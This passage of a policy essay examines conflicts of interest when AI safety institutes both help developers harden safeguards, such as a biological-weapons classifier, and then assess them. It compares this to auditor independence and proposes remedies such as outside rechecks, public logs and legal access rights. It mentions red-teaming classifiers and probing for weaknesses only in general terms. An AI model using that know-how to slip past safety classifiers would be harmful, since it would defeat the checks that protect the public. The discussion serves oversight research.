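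Readers also overstate findings. CEPA wrote that AISI's testing of GPT-5 found over a dozen flaws that could have let people make biological weapons, and that OpenAI had fixed them all by the time of release. OpenAI itself claimed much less, and conceded that sophisticated attacks were still possible after the testing and fixes. CEPA's version comes close to certifying the model as safe, and AISI had no part in writing it.

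Auditors have long had the same problem. A clean opinion does not mean that a company is well run or a good investment, but many people read it that way. Accountants call this difference the "expectation gap". Congress still applied independence rules to auditors, even though their opinions promise less than the public thinks. An institute's disclaimer deserves some credit for honesty, but biased statements, such as praise for safeguards the institute helped to improve, are unreliable even with a disclaimer.

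### How American officials came to rely on testing before release

The defence also became harder to make in the US during 2026, as officials became more interested in whether the government had tested a model before its release. CAISI's visible role in this shrank over the same months.

Under testing agreements announced in May, five developers now let CAISI test models before and after release. Axios reported that the older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were renegotiated to match the Commerce secretary's directives and President Trump's AI action plan. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, noted in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the earlier agreements had not provided for public transparency about the tests. A developer could still release a model that CAISI disliked.

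On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It set up two things:

- a classified set of tests of models' hacking abilities, used to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
- a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, which the government helps to choose

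The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work and consult several other officials, including the Commerce secretary, who acts through the director of NIST. The order does not name CAISI, so its only formal route into the process is through NIST, its parent agency. Unnamed sources told The Wall Street Journal that some officials believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

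The order expressly authorises no licensing or mandatory clearance, but in practice the government pressed harder than that. Later in June it asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* describes this as the US government's first such request to an American developer before a launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model" for releases.

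The request came from the White House offices of Cairncross and Kratsios. Axios reported no role for CAISI in it, though Lutnick, whose department includes CAISI, wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had "tested and approved" the model. That phrase is nearly the opposite of "we certify nothing". Axios' source also said officials wanted to know whether the safeguards were adequate, which is the kind of judgment that depends on a tester's independence.

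OpenAI released GPT-5.6 more widely on 9 July. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) placed the model below OpenAI's highest risk level for hacking, partly because in tests it could not carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets without human help. This is again a finding that something did not happen, and it supported OpenAI's case for release.

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reports that in June the government in effect took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by imposing export controls, then worked with the company to strengthen security before the models became available again. If the same officials helped strengthen the protections and then judged them good enough, they were reviewing their own work on a decision with large commercial consequences. Forlini does not identify the agencies involved.

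In August the administration completed the framework that the June order called for. A White House official would not give details of the measures or say how the government would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The next day officials went through the document with a group of companies and told them it would stay private. Some in the industry worried that firms left out of the briefing would not volunteer for a process they knew so little about, according to Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the government in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that Cairncross's office then declined to hand over the key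 ones.

Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the August framework gives CAISI any role, or what it would mean for a model to pass. A clean audit opinion means something because anyone can look up the accounting rules behind it. If the government said that a model had met a secret threshold, the public would have to trust the threshold as well as the tester.

### Whether anyone else could do the testing

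A developer may have to rely on the government when a test needs official secrets, as with Anthropic's nuclear classifier. The AI Security Institute said state testers have a particular advantage because they can use intelligence about real threats that developers and private evaluators lack.

But much of the testing does not require secret information. Irregular, a private security laboratory, also tested GPT-5.5's hacking abilities, and Apollo Research, a research organisation, tested it for deception. OpenAI published detailed results from both alongside those of the institutes. The excuse that there is no substitute for the institutes is therefore strong for nuclear and some biological work, but much weaker for hacking or deception.

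The US government has more than one option, even for classified work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points to federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and parts of MITRE, which already have secure facilities and experience in AI and cybersecurity. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers' money, though they do depend on the agencies that sponsor them. A centre funded by the Defense Department might judge a developer fairly but hesitate to tell the NSA, which is part of that department, that its tests were poor.

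### Who checks the institute

Shareholders can discipline an auditor by suing it and, usually, by voting on its appointment. The public has no similar power over an institute, but elected representatives do. British ministers answer to Parliament for AISI, and the National Audit Office examines how their departments spend money. Congress sets CAISI's budget and can ask the Government Accountability Office, its investigative agency, to examine the centre's work.

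In one respect this is better than the arrangement for auditors. Existing shareholders may be happy with a flattering audit, at least until they sell, while a legislator has less reason to want a flattering report on a chatbot. But public auditors mostly examine spending and procedure. They could find that AISI broke its own rules or wasted money, but they are unlikely to rerun its attacks on a model to check whether the institute gave up too soon.

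Legislators can also be slow to get results. In June, Budd asked the White House to let CAISI publish, and ABC News reported that Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. The reports had not resumed by early November. The June order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Secrecy makes the NSA's tests even harder to oversee. The Federation of American Scientists criticised the June order for letting the agency's director both set the threshold for a covered model and decide which models meet it, with no outside experts in a position to catch mistakes. Members of Congress can ask for a classified briefing on those decisions, but few could tell from it whether the tests were any good.

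## Choosing safeguards for an institute that both helps and assesses

Several existing rules stop people from assessing technology they helped to build. AI institutes could borrow from any of them, though no single rule would be enough. An institute that is barred from helping developers never has to review its own work, but developers can still withhold their models from it. A legal right to test the models solves that problem but does not prevent self-review. If an institute has already helped with a safeguard, the best remedy is usually to have someone else assess that safeguard too, as long as the institute, not the developer, chooses and pays them.

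### Rules that already cover technology assessors

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo independent audits. Under Article 37, which Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* reproduces, an auditor may not have provided the platform with non-audit services "related to the matters audited" in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to provide any in the 12 months after it. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. The clause on services doesn't mention payment, so its wording would cover the kind of free help an institute gives.

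The EU's AI Act is stricter with notified bodies, the organisations that check certain high-risk AI systems before they go on sale. *Article 31*, in the official text from the AI Act Service Desk, bars these bodies, their top managers and their assessors from any direct part in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, even ones they don't assess. Notified bodies may still use systems they need for their own operations. They may not do consultancy that might conflict with their independent judgment, and they must be independent of both the developer and its competitors.

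The international standard ISO/IEC 17021-1 similarly bars organisations that certify management systems (a company's procedures for handling something like quality or information security) from offering consultancy on such systems. New York City's Local Law 144 requires a bias audit of software that employers use to screen job applicants. Under the city's rules, a person who has ever been involved in using, developing or distributing the software does not count as an independent auditor of it.

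These rules do not bind AISI or CAISI, but they show how differently lawmakers have treated the same conflict. Under New York's approach, an institute that helped design a classifier could never assess it. Under the Digital Services Act, it could assess the classifier after a year, and under the AI Act, it should not have helped at all.

With a one-year wait, an institute that finished helping Anthropic with its safeguards in April 2026 could not have assessed the safeguards on Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1 or Opus 5.5, all of which Anthropic had launched by late September. It could still have measured what those models can do without safeguards, because the European ban covers only related services. The rules also depend on a company being able to find another assessor, which is a reasonable assumption for hiring software but not for a nuclear classifier.

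### What disclosure leaves out

AI evaluators outside government have relied more on disclosure than on bans. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of such evaluators, has a standard, AEF-1, that prohibits a developer from controlling the evaluator and requires the evaluator to disclose potential conflicts of interest.

SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, has described how it applies the standard. It states in every public report whether a developer funded the work, and refuses funding that depends on the result. Developers see its reports before publication and can have confidential business information removed, but not unfavourable findings. If SecureBio redacts something, it says whether the redaction affects its conclusions. It also publishes its own report next to the developer's, so that nobody takes its findings out of context. AISI issued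 no such report in September 2025, when OpenAI told the public that AISI considered OpenAI's safeguards "substantially strengthened".

Bak-Coleman (2026) argues in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1 has large gaps. Its checklist asks whether anyone on the evaluation "simultaneously" works for the developer or a direct competitor. This misses people who left the developer last month, have just finished consulting for it, or have a job offer from it. Scientific journals usually ask about a period of years, and PNAS asks about the previous 48 months.

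In one of Bak-Coleman's examples, an evaluator on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment. The answer was accurate, and Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. In another example, a former OpenAI employee joined METR and worked on a report evaluating OpenAI, and the report's checklist omitted the earlier job.

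The standard also allows a developer's competitor to own part of an evaluator, provided the evaluator discloses this. Goodfire, which OpenAI named as an assessor in November 2026, had taken an investment from Anthropic the year before. Bak-Coleman found no public statement on whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

For government institutes, the most serious gap concerns future access. Bak-Coleman imagines an evaluator who fears that a critical report will lose him a job offer and an invitation to do the next evaluation, and points out that no question on the checklist would reveal this fear. AISI could likewise answer every question truthfully and still fear losing access. Disclosing the fear would not help readers much, since every evaluator who wants to test a developer's next model has the same conflict.

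Bak-Coleman is a hostile critic who thinks the industry has captured these evaluations. The examples show that AEF-1 lets relevant ties go unrecorded, but they don't show that any of those ties changed a result.

### The argument over private auditors

Private evaluators are the obvious substitutes when an institute has a conflict, so their own independence matters. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system of private AI auditors that borrows heavily from accounting. Auditors would keep assessment strictly separate from consulting and publish their conflicts of interest. People moving between auditors and developers in either direction would face a cooling-off period. A body modelled on the PCAOB would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

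Strict rules might leave nobody to do the work, because many of the people who understand the most advanced models own shares in a developer or recently worked for one. The proposal therefore bars only the lead auditor from holding shares in the company under audit. Others may take part if they disclose their shares, and someone who has just left the company could do a narrow technical job under the lead auditor. Other professions often worry when one client provides 10% or 15% of a firm's revenue, but Brundage and colleagues concede that this threshold may be too low when there are so few leading developers.

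Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that do such assessments, including METR and Apollo Research. They would gain from a larger market, though the rules they propose would also apply to them.

By September 2026 the heads of several developers were calling for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting company Accenture. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate.

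More than 100 people, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter asks that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with developers, control their own reports, and keep their funding even if their conclusions are unflattering. The first condition would not stop an institute from assessing safeguards it helped build, because an institute helps for free. Like the studies of auditors' fees, this condition treats money as the main source of bias.

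Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who has audited about 30 AI companies, told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors who work inside a company, get a desk and go to staff drinks find it hard to criticise people who have become "almost your friends". The law professor Lilian Edwards called the arrangement a recipe for "cultural capture". The same could happen to institutes, whose testers have also worked closely with developers' engineers.

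Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026, six developers and chip companies have promised to hire a private outside auditor by 31 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that no date has been set for the auditors to finish.

The accord also does not define independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, complains that it does not explain who may carry out the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A developer could apparently hire the firm that designed its controls to assess them. Desai's own firm, Schellman, sells AI assessments and would probably benefit from stricter qualifications. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) argues that rules would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones, and its author would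 probably benefit too. They still have a point, although formal qualifications alone did not keep the pollution auditors in Gujarat honest.

### The case of the four-month classifier

Suppose a developer has a model that knows a great deal about biology and a classifier meant to block dangerous questions. For three months, four specialists from an institute attack the classifier and explain to the developer how they got through. In the fourth month, they also write some of the examples the developer uses to retrain the classifier. A minister then asks the institute whether the model is safe to release.

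The institute can tell the minister what the model can do without the classifier, because it did not contribute to those capabilities. It should not decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The developer or a regulator should decide that, and an auditor that did so would be acting as management. It is harder for the institute to judge whether the classifier works, because its specialists know the classifier better than any other outsider but would be assessing their own work.

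### Forbidding the help

A complete ban on helping would have prevented both the conflict and any friendships formed over four months of meetings. But the developer would not have received the institute's reports of flaws, and the institute would have learned much less about how the classifier works.

A ban on design work alone, like the one for auditors, gives up far less. The institute could still have spent the first three months attacking the classifier and explaining the results. In the fourth month, the developer would have had to use those explanations to write its own training examples, which a company able to build a leading model could presumably do. If a safeguard depends on knowledge that only governments have, the institute may have to supply part of the safeguard itself and let someone else assess it.

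Neither ban helps the minister, since the work is already done. The remaining option is a cooling-off period, but after a year the developer will probably have replaced both the model and the classifier.

### Separate teams inside the institute

The institute could assign the assessment to staff who did not provide the help. Brundage and colleagues mention a similar arrangement from company mergers, the "clean team", whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions it could distort.

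Separating the people who help a developer from those who assess it need not require more staff. People who helped one developer can assess another, much as an accounting firm consults for companies it doesn't audit, though assessors then have to learn an unfamiliar system each time. Separation is much harder if only two or three people at the institute understand a subject such as biological weapons, and CAISI is more likely than AISI to have this problem.

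The assessors could also attack the classifier for three weeks without seeing their colleagues' reports, write down what they found, and only then read the reports and continue. This would let them use the institute's knowledge without starting from its assumptions.

Using separate teams to help and to assess means that fewer people review their own work, but the institute still reviews its own. If it had spent four months on a classifier, its director would still prefer to hear that the time was well spent. This is why the audit rules on consulting apply to the whole firm. A lead assessor would need the authority to publish a report that the director dislikes, to avoid being removed the way Andersen removed Carl Bass at Enron's request.

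Governments can also split an agency in two. The US Congress did this in the 1970s with the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. A split would remove the director's conflict, but two small institutes would compete for the same few experts.

### Bringing in another assessor

Another country's institute would have no stake in whether the four months were a success. AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has nine other members, including Japan, Canada, Singapore and the European Union, so in principle it has many candidates. But AISI and CAISI both tested early versions of Anthropic's classifiers, so neither could have judged the other's work there as an outsider. The network's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) excludes red-teaming of safeguards, so members have no shared method for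 this work.

Politics could also interfere, as it did with AISI's early access and CAISI's public reports. An American government could block a test if it didn't want a foreign institute to give a verdict, or keep an American institute's verdict private if it disliked the result.

A private evaluator avoids some of these problems but needs money. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a basic assessment, lasting a few weeks to a few months, would cost roughly $300,000 to $600,000. A more thorough one might cost $1 million or more. Ten thorough assessments a year would use about two-thirds of CAISI's $15 million. If developers paid instead and chose their evaluators, they could favour lenient ones.

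To avoid this, Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a common industry fund, and the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to handle accreditation and funding. Both resemble the central fund in Gujarat, though factories there also lost the right to choose their auditor.

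An outsider with only a few weeks may miss things. In the earlier comparison of testers, which used invented figures, a clean result from a candid but hurried tester was slightly less reassuring than one from a thorough tester who was reluctant to criticise. So replacing the institute with a hurried outsider could leave the minister slightly worse informed.

Using both is much better. Assume again that a serious weakness is as likely as not. The institute fails to report a real one 44% of the time and the outsider about 52% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that a weakness exists and neither reports it is:

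*0.5 × 0.44 × 0.52 ≈ 0.11*

The chance that no weakness exists is 0.5, so if both testers report nothing, the chance of a hidden weakness is 0.11 ÷ 0.61, or about 19%. That is as good as the result from a single tester who is both thorough and candid. But the benefit depends on the two making different mistakes. If the outsider begins by reading the institute's notes and tries the same attacks, it will tend to miss the same weaknesses.

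### Approval before the help begins

Companies' audit committees approve an auditor's non-audit work in advance, and an outside board could do the same for an institute. The developer's engineers and the institute's specialists may both want to collaborate more closely, because the engineers get a better classifier and the specialists get better access. Someone who gains from neither should decide how closely they work together.

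In this case a board would probably have allowed the first three months and stopped the specialists when they began writing training examples. It could also have let them continue on condition that someone else judged the result. Setting that condition is the most useful thing a board can do, because the institute must then find another assessor before the minister is waiting for an answer.

The board must not slow down urgent repairs like those to ChatGPT Agent, so testers should be able to report a flaw without waiting for a committee to meet. The board could approve reporting and retesting once, at the start, and review any design work separately. Its members would have to understand classifiers and have no ties to developers or the institute, and few people meet both requirements. Approval also does not reduce the institute's fear of losing access.

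### Publishing the help and the findings

A public log of the institute's help would be the easiest remedy. For each change to the classifier, it would record who found the flaw, who proposed the fix, who built it and when. OpenAI's and Anthropic's accounts of their work with the institutes were vague on these points. The institute could delay publishing entries that would help attackers.

A log lets readers decide how much to discount the institute's opinion, but it doesn't remove any threats to independence, and only a few specialists are likely to read it that closely. Still, the other remedies depend on it, since nobody can enforce a ban on design work without knowing who designed what.

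The institute also needs the right to publish what it finds, and METR's recent work for Anthropic shows how much the terms matter. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) drafted a summary of its evaluation, and Anthropic could edit the text before METR signed off on it. The terms of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) were better. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information.

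METR published its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Readers know what METR concluded and that much of the reasoning is hidden. That is more than they usually learn from a system card, but they can't check the reasoning. Chiodo and Edwards had warned of this when Anthropic first proposed to keep a right to redact. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter would allow redaction only for a limited time and for specific reasons such as security and privacy.

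A government institute also needs this protection against its own government. An agreement with a developer would not have helped CAISI when officials told it to stop publishing. Only a law could provide that protection, and ministers would still want an exception for national security, which they could interpret broadly.

### A right to test the model

A legal right of access would let the institute criticise the classifier without risking its access to the next model. None of the other remedies does this reliably. But a right of access would not address self-review, because the specialists who wrote the training examples would be just as attached to them.

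EU law shows what such a right might include. The AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models through "appropriate technical means and tools". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), a campaign group that welcomed the 2026 draft of the detailed rules, under the draft this covers the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), the infrastructure it runs on, and every level of access that the developer gives its own employees.

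A good way to write the law is to define the institute's access by comparison with employees' access, which would stop a resentful developer from handing over only the finished model. But even the European wording does not oblige engineers to be helpful, and Chiodo thinks auditors need access to people more than to documents. A British law also cannot easily overrule an American order to withhold a model.

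Until such a law exists, the institute can follow the example of auditors, who qualify their opinion or decline to give one when they can't get enough evidence. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Those conclusions would matter more if customers or regulators expected to see a verdict before release.

### How each remedy fails

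Some failures would be hard for outsiders to see. The table suggests what to look for.

| Remedy | How it could fail | What would reveal the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on design work | Specialists keep designing and call it testing | The developer's records contain rules or examples that the institute wrote |
| Separate teams | The director softens the assessors' report, or staff move between teams | Dated drafts differ from the published version; staff lists overlap |
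| Another country's institute | It avoids embarrassing an ally, or its own government blocks publication | A third tester finds serious flaws it did not report; reports arrive late or not at all |
| Private evaluator | It goes easy on the developer to win more work | Random rechecks by someone else find more flaws than it did |
| Outside board | It approves everything, or the work grows after approval | It never refuses or sets conditions; the log shows work it did not approve |
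| Public log | Entries are too vague to be useful | The developer's own account credits the institute with changes the log omits |
| Right to publish | The developer redacts the important parts, or the institute censors itself | The institute must state what its conclusions rest on; former staff describe findings that never appeared |
| Legal right of access | The developer hands over the minimum | Employees have tools or test versions that the institute never received |

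A recheck is the most dependable sign in the table, because it doesn't rely on the institute or the developer to report its own failure. It is also the only one with experimental support, which comes from Gujarat. AI institutes could copy it on a small scale by picking one in five of their favourable findings at random and paying an outsider to attack the same safeguard again. A classifier is easier to retest exactly than a chimney, because it can be frozen so that the second tester attacks the same version as the first.

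Institutes could also adopt a precaution from SecureBio, which keeps a private set of test tasks and regularly checks whether models do worse on them than on the tasks it has shared. An institute helping with a classifier could similarly withhold some of its attacks from the developer. If the classifier blocks the attacks the developer has seen but not the others, the developer has fixed particular weaknesses without making the classifier much stronger. Withholding attacks leaves known weaknesses unfixed for a while, so the institute should disclose any serious ones before release.

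### What to tell the minister

No remedy can undo four months of help, but the institute can still give the minister a useful answer:

1. It reports what the model can do without the classifier, as an ordinary assessment.
2. It gives its own view of the classifier, states that it helped to build it, and attaches the log.
3. It chooses and pays an outside evaluator, who attacks the classifier for three weeks before reading the institute's notes and then continues for another three.
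4. Both publish their findings, and the developer may redact only details that would help attackers or reveal trade secrets.
5. The developer or a regulator decides whether to release the model.

At the lower of the prices above, the outside evaluation would cost less than 1% of AISI's annual budget and between 2% and 4% of CAISI's. The bigger drawback is a delay of about six weeks, which a developer trying to keep ahead of its competitors will resent. An outside board could have avoided most of the delay by requiring a second assessor in the first month.

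If the evaluator needs secret information about biological weapons, the institute will have to use people with security clearance, perhaps from one of the federally funded research centres in the US. If the developer refuses to give any outsider access to the classifier, the institute should tell the minister that nobody independent has tested it. The developer could still release the model under current law.
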